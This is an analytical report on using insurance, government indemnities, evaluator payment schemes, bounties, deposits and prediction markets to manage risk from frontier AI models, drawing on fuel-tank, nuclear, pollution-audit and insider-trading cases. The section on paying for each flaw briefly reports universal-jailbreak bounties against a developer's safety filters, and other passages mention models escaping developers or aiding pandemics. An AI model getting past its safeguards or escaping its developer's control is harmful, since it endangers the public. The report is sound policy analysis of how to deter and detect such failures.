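Finally, the insurer needs clients who can't leave when it demands expensive safeguards, but frontier developers can leave unless a law requires them to buy cover from an outside insurer. The founders of AI start-ups tend to be optimistic and comfortable with risk, and such people buy less insurance than others. The largest companies can use a "captive", a subsidiary that insures only its parent and is unlikely to raise the parent's premiums or refuse it cover because of a dangerous model.

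### Evidence from fuel tanks, cyber attacks and nuclear power

The clearest evidence that insurers can reduce accidents comes from petrol stations. Many American states ran funds that paid to clean up leaks from underground fuel tanks. When Michigan ended its fund, tank owners turned to private insurers. In *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, Yin, Kunreuther and White (2011) used 14 years of records from individual sites and found that leaks became more than 20% less frequent, or over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years. Insurers had given owners a financial reason to close or replace the tanks most likely to leak. The Cato Institute's *Does Private Insurance Reduce Environmental Accidents* puts the average clean-up at $125,000 and the total saving at about $400 million.

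The study shows that private insurers reduced the moral hazard that came with the state's cover. Because it compares private insurance with a state fund, it does not show that insured stations leaked less than uninsured ones would have. Fuel tanks are also much easier to insure than AI models, because an insurer can find out how old a tank is, and leaks are common enough to show which tanks are dangerous.

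Whether cyber insurance makes companies safer is disputed. Trout argues that insurers have priced the risk well overall, based on their loss ratio, the share of premiums they pay out in claims. The ratio was 32.4% in 2017, despite the WannaCry attack, which cost insurers about $60 million, and NotPetya, which cost them about $3 billion. It rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and has since returned to its earlier level. Trout gives 40% to 60% as the usual target, so if anything, insurers may have been charging too much in 2017.

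But a low loss ratio does not show that clients are safer. An insurer can lower its ratio by raising prices or excluding the worst attacks, and Trout acknowledges that cyber insurers exclude many catastrophes. Other kinds of policy may also have covered some of the NotPetya losses. Cyber insurers sometimes require protections such as a second login step, which probably prevents some attacks, but Schwarcz and Wolff's finding about secrecy suggests that insurers may make it harder for companies to learn from attacks. Trout gives no estimate of how many attacks cyber insurance has prevented or caused, so the evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

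Nuclear power is Trout's model for AI. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers reactor operators' liability to the public, employs engineers who inspect the plants, and their ratings affect the premiums. The insurer was already covering operators when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in 1979. The accident damaged the whole industry's reputation, and the operators decided they had to police one another.

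Nuclear plant operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and grades them. They also created Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders. An operator must belong to the institute to buy a policy, and the institute's inspection results affect the operator's premium. The institute works mainly through peer pressure, but it once brought about the dismissal of two top executives at a plant's owner by passing damaging information to the federal regulator.

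Trout considers this an unusually effective case of an industry regulating itself. But the operators became subject to peer pressure, stricter regulation and the mutual's premiums at about the same time, so nobody can tell how much the insurance contributed. The earlier insurer's inspections did not prevent Three Mile Island, and there is no way to know how many other accidents they prevented.

Trout also reviews research on other kinds of insurance, which finds effects in both directions.

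| Type of insurance | What researchers found | Stronger effect |
|---|---|---|
| Car insurance that monitors driving | Drivers who agreed to monitoring were already safer than others, and became 30% safer | Insurer's influence |
| Ordinary car insurance | One study found strong evidence that insured drivers took less care | Moral hazard |
| Pollution cover for small, frequent releases | Companies did worse in one study and slightly better in another | Unclear |
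| Pollution cover for oil spills and other disasters | Insurance appeared to reduce harm | Insurer's influence |
| Liability cover for company directors | Insurers often did little to prevent misconduct | Little influence |

The pollution results support Trout's view that insurers do more about rare disasters than about everyday accidents. But oil spills were a familiar danger by the time insurers covered them, unlike an AI model that escapes from its developer.

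### Developers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof if it can't pay for all the damage it might cause. Suppose the developer with the 2% chance of a $2 billion accident has only $500 million. It can't lose more than that, so the $20 million safeguard reduces its average losses by only $7.5 million a year. It has no financial reason to buy the safeguard, even though the safeguard prevents an average of $30 million of harm a year.

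The developer has little reason to buy insurance either. Full cover would cost at least $40 million a year, while the developer's own expected loss is $10 million. The other $30 million would buy protection for the victims. Cheaper, partial cover would not help the owners. With a $1 billion policy, the developer would still owe the victims another $1 billion and go bankrupt.

Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther make the same point about small owners of fuel tanks in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (2011). A fine after a leak does not deter a company that can escape it through bankruptcy. They argue that insurance can lead such companies to take the right amount of care even when fines and safety rules do not. The company has to pay the premium before anything goes wrong. If the law made the $500 million developer buy $2 billion of cover, and the safeguard cut its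 premium by $30 million, the developer would buy the safeguard.

Being judgment-proof may not be the main problem for the leading AI companies. Trout asks whether they could survive a $20 billion bill, which he considers the most that private insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets of hundreds of billions of dollars and could easily have paid. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere could not have, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have depended on investors being willing to give them more money. These judgements rest on 2025 figures, when investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion. Its valuation has since risen far above that, so it could probably raise the money more easily now.

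Bankruptcy would cost the owners of a valuable company its future profits as well as its present assets. Trout doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. He thinks competition and overconfidence matter more.

But that conclusion depends on the size of the accident. The $20 billion figure is an estimate of what insurers can pay, and an AI system could do far more damage than that. A $1 trillion accident would cost more than the net assets of every company Trout considers.

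### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

Trout favours compulsory insurance, but only in a form that makes insurers concentrate on disasters. He compares two versions.

| | Version he expects to achieve little | Version he recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy cover | Many developers, and businesses that use their models | The few developers of the most advanced models |
| What it covers | Many kinds of harm, most of them small, with disasters often excluded | Named disasters, which the insurer may not exclude |
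| Amount of cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Who may provide it | Almost any insurer, including a captive | Only insurers with a strong financial rating, and no captives |
| Likely result | Insurers compete for clients and wait for claims to teach them the risk | One specialised insurer studies the risk in advance |

Nobody would currently sell the recommended policy. Trout concludes from conversations with insurers that a few might offer cover of up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the sum insured. Cover above $500 million would probably be unavailable. A law that simply required $2 billion of cover could therefore stop companies from developing advanced AI.

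Trout suggests that governments encourage the developers to form a mutual, and threaten to create a joint underwriting association if they refuse. The government would then make insurers share a risk that none of them wants. He expects a mutual to charge less and invest more in safety, because it would return any surplus to the developers. Developers could also lend it engineers who understand the models, as nuclear operators lend staff to their institute.

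A mutual with so few members would spread the risk poorly. Suppose five developers each bought $2 billion of cover at 8%. The mutual would collect $800 million a year, and a single full claim would use up two and a half years of premiums. It would need large reserves or help from other insurers. Its members would also share an interest in low premiums. Trout wants the strong financial rating partly to protect the insurer from pressure to charge too little.

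Even a well-designed policy gives the insurer little reason to prevent accidents whose losses far exceed the policy's limit. Suppose a safeguard would halve the yearly chance of a $100 billion accident, from 0.1% to 0.05%. That would prevent an average of $50 million in harm a year. An insurer whose policy pays at most $2 billion would save only $1 million a year, so it would not ask for a safeguard that cost $5 million a year. If the law also limited the developer's liability to $2 billion, the developer would have no more reason than the insurer to buy it.

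Trout accepts that a legal limit on liability creates some moral hazard but thinks it would be small if the limit were high enough, because the prospect of damage beyond a certain level probably doesn't change developers' precautions much. That is plausible for precautions that prevent both large and enormous accidents, as better security against model theft might, but less plausible for a safeguard whose only purpose is to stop someone from using a model to start a pandemic.

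### A government indemnity with a price

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover. For the largest risks, it recommends combining a mutual insurer owned by developers, catastrophe bonds, special liability rules and government support.

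*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) describes in more detail how a government might provide that support. The government would indemnify developers, paying for a disaster in their place, and would charge them according to the risk.

1. The government requires a developer to join if it trains a model using more than a set amount of "effective compute". This is the number of calculations used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer's methods use them.
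2. A government agency estimates how much harm each kind of disaster would do.
3. About once a year, the government asks experts how likely each disaster is within a given time for a model trained with a given amount of compute. Most of the experts are independent, but the developers must answer too.
4. The government pays the experts under a rule that rewards honest answers.
5. It uses the answers to set a scale of fees for training runs, which stays fixed until the next survey.
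6. If a disaster happens, the government covers the developer's liability. Trout does not propose a maximum payment or a schedule.

Suppose the experts estimate a 0.05% chance that one training run will cause a $1 trillion disaster. A fee equal to the expected loss would be $500 million. If they put the chance at 0.01%, the fee would be $100 million. Few people can reliably tell a risk of one in 2,000 from a risk of one in 10,000, so the developer's fee would depend heavily on a distinction the experts might not be able to make.

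The payment rule is the Bayesian Truth Serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how the other experts will answer. An answer earns more if it turns out to be more common than people predicted. In its basic form, the score is

ln(share of experts who gave the answer / typical predicted share).

Suppose 30% of the experts choose "between 0.01% and 0.1%", and the typical prediction was that 20% would. Each expert who chose that answer scores ln(0.3/0.2), or about 0.41. If 50% choose "below 0.01%" and the typical prediction was 60%, each expert who chose that answer scores about −0.18. Prelec's full rule also rewards accurate predictions.

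The rule encourages honesty because people who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than other people do. An expert who believes the risk is high will therefore expect that answer to be surprisingly common. If she believes that enough of the others will be honest, an honest answer earns her the highest reward on average. But as with the self-resolving markets described earlier, nothing checks the answers against what actually happens, so the rule can reward a shared mistake.

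The developers also have a reason to understate the risk, since they pay the fee. If lying could save a developer $50 million, the reward for honesty would have to be worth more than that. Trout's cheaper solution is to ignore a developer's own answer when calculating its fee. The developer could then gain only by raising its competitors' fees, which makes it hard for developers to agree on low answers. But this also gives each developer a reason to exaggerate the danger of the others' models. A large majority of the respondents would be independent experts, which would limit the damage, and Trout would fine developers for collusion and reward whistleblowers.

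The government could spend the fees on safety research. Trout suggests quadratic financing, which gives more public money to projects that several developers support. Under the standard formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the private contributions. If one developer gives a project $4 million, the government adds nothing. If four developers give $1 million each, the government adds $12 million, for a total of $16 million.

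### Whether a state guarantee dulls the signal

The main objection to this plan is that developers will take less care if they know the government will pay. Fuel tank leaks in Michigan fell after the state stopped paying for them, which supports the objection. Trout also reports evidence that America's terrorism insurance programme, which does not charge insurers according to risk, creates more moral hazard among them than similar programmes abroad.

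Trout replies that governments already provide an unwritten guarantee for free, because no government can credibly promise to ignore the victims of a disaster or let an essential industry collapse. A fee would make developers pay for this protection, and those that expected a safer model to lower their fee would have a reason to build one. The government could not pay anyone after human extinction, but the fee would still act as a tax on dangerous training.

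Whether the reply succeeds depends on what can lower the fee. Trout criticises the old American indemnity for nuclear plants because its fee was the plant's maximum power output multiplied by a fixed number, so an operator could not reduce it by running the plant more safely. A fee based only on training compute would have the same fault, because it would encourage developers to train smaller models but not to make a model of a given size safer.

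To avoid this, the survey would have to ask about each developer's own safeguards, and the independent experts would need enough information to judge those safeguards. Trout sees an advantage in letting developers report what their private information implies about the risk without revealing that information. But the independent experts, whose answers count most, would then know less than the developers they are judging.

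The government would also have to keep charging the full fee when developers complained. The National Flood Insurance Program, through which the American government insures property directly, has had trouble charging enough to cover its risks, according to Trout. That program can set prices using data from floods that happen every year, but an AI indemnity would have no similar data.

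## How evaluators are paid: fees, random assignment, bounties and deposits

Insurers, bond investors and governments would rely on evaluators to find out what a model can do, and how an evaluator is paid can affect what it reports. Suppose its tests give clear evidence about whether a model has a dangerous ability. Its finding is accurate if it matches the evidence, lenient if the evaluator passes a model that should fail, and harsh if the evaluator fails a model that should pass.

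| Payment rule | Reward for an accurate finding | Reward for a lenient finding | Reward for a harsh finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tested company pays a fee | The fee, but perhaps no more work if the news is bad | The fee and a better chance of more work | The fee, and probably no more work |
| A central pool pays a flat fee and assigns evaluators at random | The fee | The same fee | The same fee |
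| The pool also checks some results and pays more for accuracy | The highest fee | A lower fee if a check exposes it | A lower fee if a check exposes it |
| A sponsor pays a bounty for each flaw | The bounty if there is a flaw, otherwise nothing | Nothing | Nothing, unless the sponsor accepts a false report |
| The evaluator earns a fee but forfeits a deposit for a false pass | The fee, and usually the deposit back | The fee and the company's goodwill, but perhaps not the deposit | The fee, and the deposit back |

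### When the tested company pays

In a hypothetical example, an evaluator makes a profit of $100,000 on each job, and a developer will need four more tests over the next few years. The evaluator has a 90% chance of winning each of those jobs if it passes the developer's current model, and a 40% chance if it fails the model. Wrongly passing the model therefore raises the evaluator's expected profit by 4 × (0.9 − 0.4) × $100,000 = $200,000, even without a bribe.

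In January 2026 AI evaluators got most of their funding from philanthropy and payments from AI developers, according to Brundage and colleagues, some of whom work for evaluators. Even an evaluator that takes no money from a developer needs that developer's cooperation to test its next model. Developers take part voluntarily and negotiate confidential contracts, which often restrict what the evaluator may publish. Brundage and colleagues think evaluators may feel pressure to avoid findings that could lose them future access.

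Credit rating agencies had a similar conflict before the financial crisis of 2008. They judged how likely borrowers were to repay, and the companies and banks that sold the debt paid for the ratings. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) summarises a study by Griffin and Tang of one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, which are bundles of debt that banks sold to investors in slices. The agency's business-oriented team issued the ratings, and an internal team monitored them. The monitoring team's judgments were more accurate, and the gap between the two teams predicted later downgrades. Differences between agencies can't explain the gap because both teams worked for the same one, but the monitoring team may have had better information.

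Strobl and Xia, whom Duflo and colleagues also cite, compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as one would expect if it rated good customers generously.

In 2008 New York's attorney general got the credit rating agencies to agree to charge for ratings upfront. An agency would then earn something even if the seller disliked its rating, but sellers still chose which agency to hire.

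### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues tested a more thorough reform in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state had required heavily polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. An auditing firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

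Factories paid an average of about $480 (at the researchers' rate of 50 rupees to the dollar) for an audit that would typically have cost about $800 to do properly. Many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 factories in two industrial regions that the researchers judged to need an audit of this type. They chose 233 of them at random for a new system, which ran through 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

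1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat $900, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew about these "backchecks" but not when they would happen.
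4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the backchecks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also made surprise backchecks at factories under the old system to compare the honesty of the two groups.

| Measure | Old system | New system |
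|---|---|---|
| Auditors' dust readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Backcheck dust readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Extra share of readings within the limit according to auditors, compared with backchecks (all pollutants) | 29 points | 5 points |
| Average amount by which auditors understated pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of factories met the dust limit, while backchecks found that 59% exceeded it. The false readings clustered just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, though auditors still reported too many readings just below the limit.

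Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were more likely to report violations at factories under the new system. The reform therefore changed how auditors behaved, and did not merely attract more honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, factories in the group with the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, mostly because of less water pollution. This estimate is less certain than the results on honesty. It falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped, and the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

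The dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from the regulator, seem to have cut pollution the most. When inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in more than 70% of cases. It did so less than 10% of the time when a factory was less than 50% over the limit.

The researchers tentatively estimated the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefit at $7,300, but warned that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They could not separate the effects of the reform's four parts, and they noted that backcheckers might start colluding with auditors if the system lasted longer than two years.

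### Applying the reform to AI

The Gujarat design would need some changes for AI evaluation. For a backcheck, a second team would need the same version of the model, the same software and the same computing budget. Two honest teams could still get different results by chance, so judging an evaluator on many results together would be fairer than judging on one.

Random assignment is also harder when there are few evaluators. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full-time on independent safety evaluation of the most advanced models, and many of their organisations specialise. A group that studies deception could not easily replace one that studies biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about a client, as an evaluator of an AI developer probably would.

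Even with a central fund, an assigned evaluator has a reason to please the developer if the developer can refuse to work with it or delay giving it the model. Gujarat's factories had to accept their auditors, and the regulator could close factories. The regulator also helped design the experiment, approving the interventions and taking part in the study team from the start, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*.

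Brundage and colleagues list several possible sources of funding for AI evaluators, including insurers, a fund run by a regulator, a levy on the industry, and business customers in high-risk sectors. They think payment by insurers or regulators deserves particular attention, but they do not recommend one model because there is little evidence on how well each works. An insurer would want accurate findings for its own use but might have little reason to publish them.

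### Paying for each flaw

A bounty pays anyone who finds a flaw and shows that it is real. Evaluators earn nothing by hiding a flaw, and the sponsor does not have to know in advance who is good at finding flaws. AI developers have used bounties to look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get a model past its safeguards on a range of forbidden questions.

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak in a prototype of its new safety filters. It reported in early 2025 that participants had spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding one. In February it opened a later version to the public for about a week, and four people passed all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a universal jailbreak. This shows how quickly a new group can find a flaw after a long search of a similar system has found none, although the first group did not necessarily miss anything,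 because the two versions differed.

A bounty that draws no successful claims is hard to interpret because the sponsor may not know how many people looked for flaws, or how hard. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has a 30% chance of having a serious flaw, and that each person who looks for it has a 5% chance of finding it. If 100 people look and find nothing, the chance that the flaw exists falls to about 0.25%, but if only five do, it falls only to about 25%.

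A fixed bounty also attracts fewer people as a model gets safer. Suppose a search costs $2,000 worth of someone's time and has a 10% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. A bounty of about $67,000 makes the search worthwhile when the chance that a flaw exists is 30%, but the bounty must be about $667,000 when that chance is 3%. If the sponsor leaves the bounty at $67,000, people will stop looking, and the lack of claims will make the model seem safer than it is.

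A bounty is useful for finding flaws to fix, but a sponsor that wants evidence of safety would also have to pay some people to search for a set time, whether or not they found anything. The sponsor would also need rules about what counts as a separate flaw, because paying per flaw encourages people to report one problem as several.

### How large a deposit must be

An evaluator's deposit gives it a reason not to pass a model falsely. Let G be what the evaluator gains from a false pass, D the deposit, and q the chance that somebody exposes the false pass before the evaluator gets the deposit back. The evaluator gains G for certain and loses D with probability q, so on average it gains

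G − qD.

Honesty pays at least as well if this is zero or less, which means that

qD ≥ G, or D ≥ G/q.

In the earlier example G was $200,000. The table gives the smallest deposit for different values of q. The last column assumes that the deposit lasts two years and that tying up the money costs the evaluator 6% a year, after any interest it earns.

| Chance of exposure, q | Smallest deposit, D | Cost of tying up the money for two years |
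|---|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million | $2.4 million |
| 5% | $4 million | $480,000 |
| 25% | $800,000 | $96,000 |
| 100% | $200,000 | $24,000 |

Retesting deters false passes at much lower cost than a very large deposit. If a retest always catches a false pass, retesting about one pass in five raises q from 5% to about 25%. At $50,000 per retest, this costs about $10,000 per pass on average and cuts the cost of tying up the deposit by $384,000. If retests catch only half of false passes, the authority must retest about two passes in five to reach the same q.

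Even the smaller cost of $96,000 would use up nearly all of the evaluator's $100,000 profit, so the evaluator would have to charge more. Evaluators might save money by backing several findings with one deposit, but this weakens the deterrent. Suppose one $4 million deposit backs five findings and q is 5% for each. An evaluator who gives five false passes gains $1 million but has only about a 23% chance of losing the deposit, an average loss of about $905,000.

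A good reputation can replace part of the deposit. If exposure would also cost the evaluator $1 million in future business, a $3 million deposit is enough when the chance of exposure, q, is 5% and the evaluator's gain from a false pass, G, is $200,000. The authority has to guess these figures, and G is especially hard to estimate. A developer that would lose tens of millions of dollars from a delayed launch could afford to pay the evaluator far more than $200,000 for a false pass.

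### Honest mistakes and hidden ones

A careful evaluator can also pass a model wrongly. If the rules take the deposit for any wrong pass, the evaluator's expected loss from passing a model is the chance that the pass is wrong, multiplied by qD. In the earlier example, the model had a 30% chance of having the ability before the test. If the test misses the ability 10% of the time, a pass has about a 4.1% chance of being wrong, and with qD at $200,000 the expected loss is about $8,200. If the test misses the ability half the time, the expected loss is about $35,300.

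This gives the evaluator a good reason to use a better test, but the evaluator can also avoid the loss by failing the model. The authority could therefore take a second deposit, which the evaluator would lose if it were caught failing a model that should have passed. The second deposit could be small, because a developer has a strong reason to challenge a false fail and would probably expose it. With the weaker test, failing the model would be a mistake about 82% of the time. If the chance of exposing that mistake were 90%, the expected loss from a second deposit of about $48,000 would cancel the $35,300 that the evaluator saved by failing the model.

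The authority could instead take the deposit only if the evaluator was dishonest or careless. That would protect honest evaluators, but somebody would have to prove what the evaluator knew, so q would be lower and the deposit would have to be larger.

Large deposits would exclude many of the organisations that now evaluate AI systems. Brundage and colleagues estimate that METR has 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research, another non-profit evaluator, has 15 to 20. An insurer could post the deposit for a small evaluator, but the insurer would then bear any loss, and the evaluator would have less reason to be careful unless its premium depended on its record.

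Deposits work worst for rare disasters. Suppose a model with a dangerous ability has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster that reveals it. If nothing else can expose the mistake, q over two years is about 0.2%, and the deposit must be $100 million. Retesting raises q only if the second test finds what the first missed. If every known test misses the ability, q is close to zero and no affordable deposit will work.

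Somebody also has to decide whether a finding was wrong, which can be difficult. In AISI's tests of Mythos Preview, a later version of the model solved a simulated attack that the earlier version could not, so an evaluator who had failed to get the earlier version to solve it would not have made a mistake. A finding therefore has to state the version, software and budget it covers, as a well-written prediction market contract would.

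Whoever decides if an evaluator forfeits its deposit should not profit from the decision. Giving the forfeited money to whoever exposed the mistake would encourage more people to retest models, but some might make false accusations. Destroying the money would remove that temptation, but also the financial incentive to retest. In Hossain and colleagues' proposed market, the platform keeps the stake of a challenger who loses a dispute over evidence.

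### Numerai's stakes on predictions

Numerai, a hedge fund, already asks people to stake a cryptocurrency token called NMR on the models they build to predict the stock market. It combines the models' predictions and trades on the result. According to Numerai's *Staking*, a model with no stake has no influence on the combined prediction, because Numerai wants evidence that participants believe in what they submit.

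Under the rules that Numerai planned for its main contest from November 2026, it scores each prediction over 60 days. The stake then grows or shrinks by

8 × NCORR + 32 × NMMC,

where NCORR measures how well the predictions match what happened and NMMC measures how much they add to the combined prediction. A participant can gain at most 200% of the stake and lose at most 100%. If someone stakes 100 NMR and scores 0.02 on the first measure and 0.005 on the second, she gains 32 NMR. If both scores are negative by the same amounts, Numerai destroys 32 of her tokens.

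The unequal limits could reward luck. A participant with no skill whose total score was equally likely to be +2 or −2 would gain 50% on average. Scores that extreme are probably very rare, so this is unlikely to matter much.

Numerai has a big advantage over a body that tests AI for dangerous abilities, because it can use share prices to judge every prediction within months. A bad prediction is almost certain to be exposed, so the stakes can be small. Participants must still trust Numerai to keep score. Its *Staking* page says that the company makes payouts in a second contest, Signals, at its discretion, using a target it does not disclose.

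Numerai destroys the tokens that participants forfeit, and argues that it therefore does not profit when they lose. But destroying tokens makes the remaining ones scarcer, which might benefit anyone who holds many.

### Staked checks of AI agents

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard for Ethereum, a blockchain on which people run financial software. It is meant to help AI agents from different organisations decide whether to trust one another. It describes three public registers, one each for agents' identities, feedback from their clients, and independent checks of their work.

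Ethereum's *ERC-8004* explains how the checks work:

1. The agent's owner names a validator and provides a link to the inputs and outputs of a job.
2. The validator checks the job, perhaps by running it again with money at stake, and posts a score from 0 to 100.
3. Anyone can read the score, and the validator can revise it later.

The standard leaves each validation service to decide how much validators must stake and when they lose their stake. Because the agent's owner chooses the validator, validators would have the same incentive to be lenient as an auditor paid by the company it audits, unless the stakes were large enough to outweigh that incentive.

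A developer of one such service, AgentChain, describes its rules in the discussion thread *ERC-8004*. The client pays money into escrow, and the agent that does the job locks up collateral. For a limited time, anyone can dispute the result. In a dispute, the two sides repeatedly narrow down the part of the computation they disagree about until one step remains, which takes 11 rounds for a job of four billion steps. The software checks that step, and the loser forfeits its collateral to the winner.

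This account is unverified and comes from someone promoting the service. The method could expose false results cheaply, so small stakes might be enough. But it can only show whether a computer ran the program correctly. If an evaluator ran a poor test exactly as described, nobody could win a dispute by showing that a better test would have found a dangerous ability.

ERC-8004's record of staked checks is almost empty. Its identity register went live on Ethereum's main network in January 2026, but *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no confirmed launch of its register for independent checks by 13 May on the main networks it studied. *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) also describes that register as not yet meaningfully populated.

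The feedback register shows how ratings can fail when reviewers have little to lose. On the three blockchains that Xiong and colleagues studied, the median cost of faking or destroying a reputation was about 5 cents or less. They flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as apparently fake accounts acting together. Without these accounts' reviews, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, and 78% and 87% on the other two blockchains, had no valid feedback left.

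### Whether stakes make findings more accurate

Numerai's case for staking is its own account of its product. Its published simulation of the newer staking system shows how much participants would have earned, not whether stakes improve predictions. Numerai scores staked and unstaked predictions the same way, so someone could compare the two groups. But people presumably stake more on models that have already done well, so staked models might perform better even if staking had no effect.

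The second year of the Gujarat experiment gives better independent evidence that money tied to accuracy can improve reports. When the accuracy payments began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system, after allowing for earlier trends. All the auditors in the new system became eligible for these payments at the same time, so there was no randomly chosen comparison group without them. The auditors also did not put up their own money, and even the least accurate received $700 per audit.

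A direct test would require a randomly chosen group of evaluators to post deposits, while the others did the same work for the same fee without one. A second team would then retest the models that both groups had evaluated. Random assignment would separate the effect of the deposit from the tendency of confident evaluators to volunteer for one.

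## Insider trading, manipulation and dangerous disclosure

Employees of an AI developer are the first to know when a model will be released, how it scored and which of its safeguards failed. Unlike an evaluator who posts a deposit to back an openly reported finding, they can profit from what they know without reporting anything, by buying contracts before the information becomes public.

### What insiders have done so far

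In early 2026 OpenAI fired an employee after an internal investigation found that the person had used confidential company information on prediction markets such as Polymarket. According to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*, which draws on reporting by Wired, the data company Unusual Whales flagged 77 positions in 60 trading accounts as probable insider bets on OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in 2025, 13 accounts opened and together bet $309,486 on the launch date.

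These flags are only suspicions. A new account that bets correctly just before a launch may belong to an employee, or to someone who heard a rumour or guessed well. The same is true of four Polymarket accounts that, The Information reported, together made over $13,000 when OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, two days before the deadline in their bets.

Prosecutors allege that a Google software engineer used an account called "AlphaRaccoon" to trade at least 23 contracts on Google's list of the year's most popular searches after seeing the list before it was published. He made about $1.2 million, according to The Block's *US charges Google engineer with using internal search data*.

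Some people welcome insider trading. Shayne Coplan, the head of Polymarket, has praised his market for giving people a "financial incentive to divulge information". *How valuable are prediction markets for wake up / transparency?*, a post on an internet forum, predicts that markets will keep the public and policymakers aware of what is happening inside AI labs, partly by revealing what insiders know. An employee who has signed a confidentiality agreement cannot publish a worrying test result, but if she buys contracts, she will move the price.

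The known and suspected trades give this argument little support. Those on OpenAI mostly concerned product launches, and the bets on the browser gave less than two days' warning, which is too short even for AISI's automated tests, since they take a few days. Insiders also have little reason to trade on the questions that matter most for safety, because contracts on those questions attract far less money than contracts on release dates. In the earlier example of a subsidised market with b at $1,000, an employee who knew that Model X would pass could make at most $693, and few people would risk their jobs for that.

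Insiders also drive other traders away. Suppose, with invented figures, that a contract is worth 50 cents on public information, that one trader in five is an employee who knows the outcome, and that the rest buy and sell at random. A dealer will sell more often when the contract is going to pay, so she must ask 60 cents to break even. For the same reason, she can bid at most 40 cents. An outsider whose research puts the probability at 58% has no reason to trade at those prices, so the research doesn't affect the price.

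A subsidy does not solve this problem. In the earlier example, a sponsor needed a b of about $260,000 to repay an evaluator for a $50,000 test. If there is an even chance that an employee will trade on the answer while the evaluator is still testing, b must double to about $519,000. The sponsor could then lose up to $360,000, and half the time the subsidy would go to an employee who learned the answer at work without paying for a test.

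Finally, an employee who discovers a dangerous ability earns the most if nobody else learns of it until she has finished trading, so she has a reason to delay telling the safety team. A developer that fears leaks may also let fewer of its staff see test results. The forum post concedes that people sometimes change their behaviour in undesirable ways when they expect information to leak.

### What the law forbids

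The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates event contracts as swaps, a kind of financial contract. Its Rule 180.1 prohibits intentional or reckless deception in trading them. The rule does not stop people from trading on information that others lack, but it does prohibit misappropriation, which means using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source. Under American securities law, a company's staff also owe a duty to its shareholders, but an event contract has no shareholders.

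By October 2026 the CFTC had brought four cases over prediction markets. National Law Review describes all four, and Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026) gives the terms of the two settlements.

| Trader | What he knew or controlled | Alleged or admitted profit | Main accusation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Army soldier | Classified plans to capture Venezuela's president | About $410,000 on Polymarket | Misappropriation | Pleaded not guilty to criminal charges |
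| Google engineer | Unpublished search rankings | About $1.2 million on Polymarket | Misappropriation | Asked the court to dismiss the case |
| White House teleprompter operator | The text of the president's coming speeches | $107,539 on Kalshi | Misappropriation | Repaid the profit, plus a $65,000 penalty and a three-year trading ban |
| Former congressman George Santos | Whether he would attend the State of the Union address | $17,570 on Kalshi | Manipulation | Repaid the profit, plus a $17,500 penalty |

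The CFTC accused Santos of making misleading statements about whether he would attend. It did not accuse him of insider trading, because the information was his own.

The CFTC has not brought a case over an AI model, but its rule would clearly cover a developer's employees. National Law Review quotes the CFTC's explanation that a duty can come from a law, an agreement, an understanding or some other source. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model under a confidentiality contract would therefore have a duty to the developer, and so would an auditor working for an insurer. An evaluator who spends her own money testing a publicly available model has no such duty and may trade on what she learns, which helps sponsors because they want to attract such traders.

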